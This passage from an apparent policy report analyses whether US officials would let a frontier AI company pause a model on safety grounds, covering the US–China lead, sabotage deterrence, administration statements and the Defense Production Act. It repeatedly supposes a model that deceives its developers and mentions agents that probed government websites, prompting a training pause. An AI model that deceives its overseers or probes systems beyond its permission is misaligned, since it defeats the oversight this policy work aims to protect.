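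The calculation also assumes that people work as fast under orders as they did before. If the forced company worked at only two-thirds of its normal speed, it would make four months of progress in six months and reach 12 on the table's scale. The second company would also be at 12 by then, without coercion.

Someone who thinks the race has a finish line will reject the averaging. They would say that a two-month delay does no harm unless it stops America from getting there first, in which case America loses everything. Some advocates of a pause accept part of this reasoning. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's position, which is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the group would resume "as slowly as possible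 without losing to China." It believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

### How large is the American lead?

In June 2026, after leaving his post as White House AI czar, David Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A year earlier, he had said China was three to six months behind (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). He was warning against too much regulation both times, so his policy conclusion didn't depend much on the size of the lead.

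Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Other trackers compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. This roughly approximates the gap between the US and China, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release many of the best open-weight models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, measures how many months earlier a closed model reached each leading open model's score. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a larger gap on those with private questions, which developers can't train for. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) each give an estimate from autumn 2026.

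| Source | Estimated lag | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, in Moriarty | 6 to 9 months | His own judgment, June 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Chinese models since 2023, on its index |
| Epoch AI | 4 months on average | Open-weight models from January 2026, on the same index |
| yaroslavvb | 3.4 months | Best open-weight model in June 2026, on Artificial Analysis's index |
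| *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months (public tests), 8 to 10 (private tests) | Open-weight models |
| Parrack | "Few month" lead | American lead in research and development, October 2026 |
| Ahmed | Up to 9 months | Where Chinese models may end up under chip controls and limits on copying American models |

A lead of three to nine months fits most of these figures, which puts the example's eight months near the top of the range. With a four-month lead, a pause by one company would still leave America two months ahead, but a six-month pause by every American company would put China two months ahead.

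Some widely reported estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI are percentages, which don't translate into months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. That figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56% of the time. A lead that small could still take months to close, or the gap could be larger on difficult work.

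These measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. A company is most likely to pause a model it hasn't released, so the true lead at that moment could be longer than the published one.

Parrack thinks the real American advantage is computing power, not a lead measured in months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If China spent half of its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over to run AI systems across its economy and armed forces. If he is right, a pause in research that left existing models running would sacrifice much less power than the race argument implies.

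### How close are the American companies to one another?

The gap between American companies (d in the model) determines whether substitution works, and it is harder to express in months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. When two American companies are ahead of the best Chinese model, as they were on that index, a pause by one company alone can't lose the American lead. But the lead was narrow. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat the OpenAI model on 19 and the Anthropic model on 12.

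Companies also copy one another's breakthroughs quickly. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed with their own. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release, even with limited public information. These cases suggest that d is usually measured in months, and two months is a plausible guess for the top companies.

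Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American frontier developers against dozens of strong Chinese ones. The United States could probably absorb one company's pause, and perhaps a second. After that it would start to fall behind as it would in a national pause, while China could lose several labs and still keep its pace.

### What the model leaves out

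Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. A month's pause during such an acceleration loses more progress than one before it. The model doesn't account for this because it treats every month alike.

The effect of a pause also depends on which work stops. According to Lifland, delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He expects a bigger effect from a "waiting period," during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. A 14-day wait, applied to each new model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. So p should measure the progress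 lost, which may amount to much less time than the pause itself, and an official who forced a company to restart one training run might gain only days.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's files, copy research secrets, or train its own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). In that case, forcing a company to build a better model would help both countries. A pause could give the company time to improve its security.

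Because China copies American work, Kokotajlo argues, a slowdown in America would also slow China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from American models, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask how large the gap would be if America slowed down. If half of China's progress depended on new American work, a six-month stop by every American company would reduce America's lead by roughly three months instead of six.

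Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that speed, America could make up a two-month delay in a little over two months and a six-month delay in about seven. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan also said that Chinese labs were short of computing power because of export controls and limited capital.

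But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. By yaroslavvb's measure, America's lead shrank from nearly ten months in late 2024 to between two and three and a half months. If that measure is right, America's extra computing power has not so far widened its lead.

### Race arguments as a way to resist safeguards

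Abiri argues that companies and politicians use the race with China to get rid of rules they dislike. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without burdening developers with European-style rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points to the contracts at stake, including a $249 million Pentagon deal for the data company Scale in 2022.

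Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice," and thinks it makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
3. Getting there first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

Abiri disputes the first assumption with figures from Arena, where the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The second assumption looks weak for ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would cost perhaps 1% to 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. Against the third assumption, Abiri argues that racing without safeguards gives adversaries the same dangerous capabilities a few months later and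 leaves everyone with systems they can't control.

His evidence on lasting leads is less damaging than it looks. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese developers have stayed close but haven't taken the lead on Epoch's index. The American lead is short, but American companies keep renewing it, so it could be worth protecting.

Abiri is writing about regulation, while a safety pause is a company's own decision. An official who overrides a pause still needs something like all three assumptions, and the second fails if a competitor can take over within two months. But the motives differ, because the race argument helps a company resist regulation and would be used against a company that has paused. The paused company's domestic competitors would probably rather take its customers than see it forced to resume, so pressure to resume would have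 to come from officials who believe the argument or agencies that want that particular model. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, fears that governments afraid of falling behind could tolerate catastrophic risks.

### Sabotage of a runaway project

Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to consider sabotage in response to American progress, while the race argument usually assumes that China would only work faster. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence could covertly spoil the rival's training runs, then launch cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centers. They argue that this threat already discourages any country from trying to dominate the others through AI.

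A state has two reasons to sabotage a rival's AI project: the project might succeed and give the rival overwhelming power, or its builders might lose control of it. If Washington ordered a company to resume work on a model that the company had publicly described as deceptive, it would give Beijing both reasons, by showing that America was racing and that the people who knew the system best thought it unsafe. Leaving the pause in place would remove one of those reasons and weaken the other.

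There are precedents for attacks of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against data centers. Iran's example is evidence that a state will attack data centers, but it doesn't show that one would risk war with a nuclear power to stop a training run.

Barnett and Scher write that the threat can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that cyberattacks would work against a wealthy, state-backed project. If such projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. A government that overrode a pause and moved the work to a heavily protected site could leave China to choose between accepting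 the risk and threatening missile strikes.

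## What has the US government said about slowing frontier AI since 2023?

Since January 2025, the Trump administration has refused to organize a slowdown of frontier AI, usually citing China as the reason. In September 2026, two of Trump's advisers added that a company worried about its own model was free to stop. Their remarks are the closest thing on record to an official promise to leave a paused company alone. But no leading company was proposing to stop at the time, and neither adviser had the authority to commit the president.

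### From oversight to acceleration

A pause became a public issue in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The Biden administration chose oversight instead. Its October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their training runs and safety test results. The order didn't require anyone to slow down, but if a company had announced a pause, officials might already have seen some of the evidence behind it.

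Amodei now writes that pausing would have made little sense in 2023. Models then weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers with the extra time. He thinks today's models are different because they misbehave in ways researchers can study.

Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and told his agencies to plan for lasting American dominance in AI, as Garekar recounts in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government would be capable of a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might continue while America stopped, leaving Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

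Vance's answer is unusual because he treated the question as open. He didn't dismiss the danger or call a pause wrong in principle. Like Bessent, though, he was talking about the whole country rather than a single company.

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, the plan promotes innovation by removing regulations and reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's past actions. It also prioritizes model testing, national security risk assessments, and interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. A company would use these methods to find out whether its model was deceiving it, but the plan has no provision for slowing development if they reveal something alarming.

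Another executive order, in June 2026, let companies decide whether the government should review their new models. That month, the White House also used export control law to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for a couple of weeks, a power Garekar calls a "kill switch." By that summer, the administration had rejected general rules but had shown that it would stop a particular model when it saw a security threat.

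### The letter from the companies' staff

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking for tools to slow AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. It had 1,224 when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and more than 1,300 by August 4.

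According to Nolan, the letter's signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories fear that this could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results. They want "the option to buy time" because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

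The letter's signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause." Agreeing to the letter would have committed Washington to research and diplomacy but would not have limited what American companies could build that year.

The day after the letter came out, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The officials so had at least six weeks to consider the idea before Amodei made it a national debate in September.

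Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the letter on August 4. He went further than the letter by calling for mandatory rules on AI where national security, critical infrastructure or biological risks are at stake.

### What Amodei asked of Washington

Garekar dates the publication of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* to Saturday, September 12. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, puts it two days before remarks Trump made on Sunday, September 13, which would be Friday, September 11. Saturday is more likely, because Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote the following Thursday that the essay had come out over the weekend.

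Amodei proposed three steps, and each needed something from government:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to make other companies match it.
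2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult, so Amodei wanted government support. Stanciuc reports that he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

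Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Unlike a safety pause at a single company, his proposal would apply to every company and allow work to continue.

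Altman agreed with him the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to Stanciuc. Elon Musk of xAI agreed too. Garekar also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, disagreed and dismissed the risks as overblown.

Some critics who want more regulation were suspicious too. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." A slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead, but that objection is much weaker against a company that stops by itself, because stopping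 alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

### The administration's replies

Trump responded on September 13, telling reporters that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins," Stanciuc reports. He said "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that," then complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would never happen.

Trump was blunter the next day. He joined by phone while Huang was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. On social media, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that he also considered the industry already regulated and thought the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT."

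In these remarks, Trump rejected new rules and a slowdown of the whole industry, but he didn't address a company that pauses on its own. A president who believes the danger is invented would probably doubt the evidence behind such a pause, and he could conclude that the company was holding the country back for no good reason.

David Sacks, the former AI czar who still advised Trump, directly addressed the case of a single company pausing on its own. In a September 13 post, which Garekar quotes, he told the companies that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, "I support your decision to be responsible," and added, "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

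Sacks was hostile to the rest of the plan. He said it smacked of regulatory capture, in which established companies obtain rules that keep out newer rivals. He also doubted that the companies' motives were purely altruistic, because they would face enormous legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That argument helps a paused company more than Sacks may have intended, because if avoiding lawsuits is a respectable reason to slow down, the company doesn't need to convince officials that it is acting altruistically.

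His post didn't offer the antitrust waiver that Amodei had asked for, though, which only companies acting together would need.

Michael Kratsios took much the same position on Fox News on September 20, saying the administration believes a worried company should just stop. According to 凤凰网科技, which cites Business Insider, he added that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before.

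Kratsios didn't specify those tools in the reported remarks. Earlier in 2026 the administration had used export controls against two Anthropic models and then, as Nolan reports, made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Because both steps held models back, his warning seems to be for companies that release something dangerous, rather than a threat against a company that has stopped.

Both advisers treat safety as the developer's responsibility, which explains why they could refuse to coordinate a slowdown and still tell a company it was free to stop. This view also gives officials a reason not to force a company to restart a model it had called dangerous, because they would then take on that responsibility and much of the blame if something went wrong.

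### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump brought the companies to the White House on September 29, where he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence."

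The accord calls for four layers of controls at companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Mascellino explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

- The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that its models don't break into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
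- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord acknowledges that laws might eventually be appropriate but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

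The accord offers some help to a company that pauses. The company would already have promised to fix the problem if monitoring showed that a model was deceiving its developer, and halting the model is an obvious first step. The company could then say it was keeping a promise that Trump had also signed. But the four layers include no rule on when a company must halt a model or who decides when it can restart, and a moral commitment would not protect the company in court if the government ordered it to resume.

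The administration had also taken small steps toward some of Amodei's other requests. In the second part of his essay, he credits the White House with moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Kratsios had said on Fox News that talks with Beijing could be productive if they focused on avoiding shared risks.

| What Amodei asked for | What the administration did |
|---|---|
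| Require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators | Obtained a voluntary promise of independent outside auditors or evaluators |
| Support agreements among companies on standards and pace | Obtained a promise of regular meetings on safety standards, with no limit on pace |
| Seek coordination with authoritarian governments | Took steps toward an incident hotline with China |

On October 4, five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It appears to be the "AI Force" he had promised on September 19, when he also said his administration would do nothing to stifle AI. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Its members include Vance, Sacks, the defense secretary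 and the Treasury secretary.

The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. It would be a natural place to explain how the government would respond to a company that paused development.

The force could also handle such a case. Its leaders come from agencies that specialize in foreign threats, competition and consumer protection, so they would have reasons to take a company's warning seriously. The warning would also reach the defense secretary, whose department might be using the model. Nobody on the force is specifically responsible for protecting the company's right to stop.

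### Amodei's position in November

The accord didn't satisfy Amodei, and in November he published a second essay proposing legislation based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing at the frontier. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and he announced further voluntary steps.

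Amodei also rejects pausing AI development as a whole in that essay, so officials who refuse a national pause can now cite the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down. They would be wrong to cite him against a company that holds back one model, as it might have to if the model were deceptive. He writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong."

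Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when the September argument began. Garekar describes loose proposals, growing pressure from voters before the midterm elections, and no firm plan to act. Calls for action came from both parties. In late November, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, urged Congress to work toward international guardrails, according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*. Neither Gottheimer's statement nor Fitzpatrick's appeal was about a law protecting companies that pause, which would settle much more than an adviser's social media post.

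### Would officials let the leading company stop?

The administration risked nothing when Sacks and Kratsios told Amodei to go ahead and stop, because he had said plainly that he wasn't proposing to halt training. The remarks also gave them a good argument against regulation, since the government seems to have less need to regulate companies that are free to stop. An official can believe that argument and still change his mind if a company does stop and the Pentagon loses a model it relies on.

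The speakers also differ in how much say they would have.

| Official | Reported position | Role if a company paused |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Rejects a slowdown and wants companies to police themselves | Decides; holds the powers of the Defense Production Act |
| Vance | Didn't know in 2025 whether the US could pause | Vice president; member of the task force |
| Bessent | The US can't pause because China won't | Treasury secretary; member of the task force |
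| Sacks | Supports a worried company's decision to slow down | Adviser; member of the task force |
| Kratsios | A worried company should just stop | White House science adviser |

The two officials who said most clearly that a company may stop could advise against forcing it to resume, but they couldn't rule that out, as Trump could. At the signing of the accord, he praised "tremendous self-policing," which fits his advisers' remarks, but he doesn't seem to have said what he would do if self-policing led a company to withdraw its best model. The defense secretary's view would also matter a great deal, and his department had threatened Anthropic in February for refusing its terms.

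No official is known to have opposed OpenAI's training pause in late September. If Radar Digital is right that training resumed on October 1, it was still paused when Brockman signed the accord beside Trump. The administration evidently could tolerate a leading company's pause while celebrating the speed of American AI development. But this pause was easy to tolerate, because OpenAI had promised to resume, it lasted less than two weeks, and the agents that prompted it had been probing the government's own websites.

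A harder test would be an open-ended pause by a company with a clear lead over its American competitors, on a model that government agencies wanted. While other American developers are close behind, officials can say "just stop" and buy from one of them. If there were no good substitute, Bessent's argument about China would apply to the company's pause almost as strongly as to a national one, and Sacks's promise of support would become harder to keep.

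The government's response could also depend on which company paused. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman," and Sacks had already accused him of seeking regulatory capture. If Anthropic paused, officials might suspect a political maneuver and demand to see the evidence. They would have less reason to suspect a company on better terms with the White House, or one whose finding an outside evaluator had confirmed. Embedded evaluators could therefore protect a company's freedom to pause, as well as check its safety work, because officials wouldn't have to take the company's word.

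The statements are fairly good evidence that the administration would leave a company alone during a short pause with a stated end, but much weaker evidence about a long one. A commitment from the president or the defense secretary would be stronger evidence, especially if it covered models already in government use. A clause in a Pentagon contract letting a supplier withdraw a model on safety grounds would also be stronger evidence, because the department would have to accept the possible loss of a model before it knew which one it might lose.

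## Could the Defense Production Act be used to order a paused company back to work?

The Defense Production Act lets a president make companies fill defense orders first, but it doesn't clearly let him make a company finish a model that it stopped training on safety grounds. His legal case would be strongest if he ordered something the company already sold, and would weaken as the order came closer to demanding new research. No president is known to have tried to use the act on a paused AI company.

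Congress passed the Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to turn civilian industry toward military production. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress renewed only three of the Act's seven original titles in 1953, dropping the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, and settle labor disputes. To force a paused company to resume work, the government would have to rely on Title I, which lets the president give orders to companies. Title III offers companies money to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions, information-gathering powers and other general provisions.

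### What the president may order

The main section of Title I, which the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* numbers 4511, gives the president three powers:

- He can give a defense contract priority, so that the supplier performs it before its other work.
- He can make anyone he finds capable of performing such a contract accept it.
- He can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

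*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the first power moves the government to the front of the queue for a product that other customers can also buy. Agencies use it routinely, including for software. The other two powers are largely untested. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. It has barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, whom Rozenshtein cites.

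These powers leave most of the judgment to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a further condition, that he must find the material scarce, critical and essential to defense. Under the statute, though, this condition applies only when the government uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so an order to one company for one model probably wouldn't trigger it.

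The Act's definitions are broad enough to cover AI. The president can designate any technology essential to national defense as a "critical technology," and the "services" he can order include work needed to develop an item that uses such a technology. On a literal reading, training a frontier model could be one of these services. Rozenshtein thinks the government could make this argument for retraining a model, but he isn't sure courts would accept it.

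### When a company may refuse

Under the Commerce Department regulations that implement these powers, a company must normally accept a "rated order," meaning a contract that carries a defense priority. The rule, which FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces, also forbids a supplier to charge more for a rated order or attach worse terms than it would for a comparable ordinary one, so a paused company couldn't avoid the order by quoting a prohibitive price.

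A company that can't deliver on time must turn the order down, but it also has to offer the earliest date it can meet. Being busy with less urgent work is no excuse, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office that runs the system. The regulations then list grounds on which a company may choose to refuse, and three of them matter here:

- The buyer won't accept the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
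- The order is for an item the company doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and hasn't sold any for two years.

The last of these grounds for refusal fits an unreleased model rather well, if a court treats the model as separate from the items the company sells. Danger is not one of the grounds. The Commerce Department can also direct that the grounds don't apply, so the company's right to refuse depends on an agency that answers to the president. If the department took that right away, the company would have to argue that the Act itself didn't authorize the order.

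Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier AI company, but its executives would take the possibility of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order, and defying the court would be contempt.

Section 707 of the Act protects a company from liability for what it does to comply with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. That could matter to AI companies, given the legal liability that Sacks thinks they face. But in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that section 707 gives companies a defense against claims and doesn't require the government to reimburse them for settlements. Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the government during the Vietnam War had sued to recover what they spent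 settling veterans' claims.

### A broad reading and a narrow one

Rozenshtein was writing in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening to use the Act to change the terms on which Anthropic supplied its Claude models. He asks whether the Act can force a company to supply a product it doesn't already make, and whether such an order would demand a new product or an existing one on different terms.

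FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security take the view that the government can require a company to accept a contract for something it doesn't ordinarily make. The statute gives this view some support, because its test is whether the president finds the company capable of doing the work, and a company can be capable of making things it has never sold.

Baker reads the Act more narrowly. If Congress wanted to compel companies to supply unfamiliar products, he argues, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law," and it isn't. Rozenshtein finds partial support for Baker in the regulation that lets companies refuse orders for things they don't supply.

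The second question is just as open to argument. If the Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions, it could argue that the model would be the same and only the contract would change. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service, so a version without them is a product it doesn't sell. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government in this dispute, but he considers a model retrained to remove its safeguards much more like a new product.

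Finishing a stopped training run would be closer to retraining, since the company would have to do more development before it had anything to deliver. But the government could argue that the company had planned to build this model anyway, an argument it lacks in the retraining case.

The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones suggest how a judge might react. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to compel Apple. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts carry out powers they already have but doesn't itself authorize anyone to compel production. The Defense Production Act does, so the government would have a stronger case. Rozenshtein still thinks courts might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

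### An order for a half-trained model

Suppose a developer sells its current model to the Pentagon and is halfway through training the next one. Tests suggest the new model is deceiving the people building it, so the developer stops training. The Pentagon then sends a rated order for the new model, to be finished and delivered in six months.

The developer would first reply that it has never supplied this model to anyone. The Pentagon could answer that the company is in the business of supplying AI models and that each one updates the last. It might add that a truck maker couldn't refuse an order for next year's truck just because none had left the factory. This argument has some force, because customers often buy access to a changing series of models under one contract. But unlike a truck maker, the developer can't know how its unfinished product will behave, and it stopped because it didn't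 like what it was learning about the model. If the Commerce Department removed this ground for refusal, a judge would have to choose between Baker's reading and the agencies'.

The developer could also argue that it can't fill the order. It has the chips, code and staff, so it could evidently finish the training run. But if the contract requires a model that reliably follows instructions, the developer can truthfully say that it doesn't know how to make this one do so and can't give an earliest delivery date. If the contract requires only a completed training run, the argument probably fails. In that case, though, procurement officials would have to sign an order for a model whose maker had warned that it might deceive its users, and few would want to.

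The Act does not assign anyone to judge whether the model is safe. The president decides what national defense needs, and the developer cannot refuse on safety grounds. It could ask the Commerce Department for an exception because of unusual hardship, but it would have to comply in the meantime unless the department agreed to wait. A valid federal order would also override any state safety law that prohibited the work.

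A judge would probably first consider the safety evidence when deciding whether to block the order during the lawsuit. The developer would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm if the order stayed in force, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it. Evidence that the model is deceptive bears on all of these except the likelihood of winning, which depends mostly on how the judge reads the Act.

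The Pentagon would ask the court to defer to its view of what defense requires, and courts often do. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), for instance, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training that lower courts had imposed to protect marine mammals. It relied heavily on senior officers' judgment that the Navy needed the training. A company's account of the risks would therefore count for more if outside evaluators or the government's own testers had seen the same results.

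Bullock expects a company that fights an order to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. That would be sensible in a dispute over contract terms, but it is much less attractive when complying means running the training that the company considers dangerous. A supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, or 10 if the order carries the highest rating, so the company could sue before it restarted anything. For some orders concerned with emergency preparedness, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lets the government set a shorter limit, which can be a matter of hours.

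If the company won, the judge could suspend the order and stop officials from prosecuting the company for ignoring it. But the ruling wouldn't require the Pentagon to keep the company as a supplier or prevent the Pentagon from buying a competitor's model.

The Pentagon could avoid much of this argument by ordering the company to hand over its latest checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. A checkpoint can run, though it may be unpolished and less capable than the finished model. The order would be compelled access, because it would require no further training. The company could still object that it doesn't sell checkpoints, but no judge would have to approve forced research. If the Pentagon obtained the files, its own engineers or a competitor's could try to continue the training run while the original developer remained paused.

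### Ordering the computers instead

An order for computing capacity would raise fewer doubts. Cloud companies rent out computing power every day, so a rated order would be for an existing product on its usual terms. Many AI developers rent from the same companies. The government could therefore take priority over a paused developer's work without sending the developer an order.

If the developer owned its data centers and didn't rent them out, it could refuse an ordinary rated order on the grounds that it doesn't provide the requested service. The government would then have to use the allocation power, which covers facilities. The Act defines these to include buildings and services connected with their use. In *AI 2027*, the fictional president uses the Act in roughly this way against OpenBrain's competitors. But a court would have little recent practice to guide it, and allocating chips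 across the whole market would probably require the scarcity finding.

The company could hardly argue that its chips were unsafe, but an order for them would give the government machines without the model or the people who know how to train it. The government would most likely use such an order to help a competitor or a government laboratory move ahead, which is a form of substitution and would leave the pause in place.

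The table orders the possible demands on a company roughly from the strongest legal case to the weakest.

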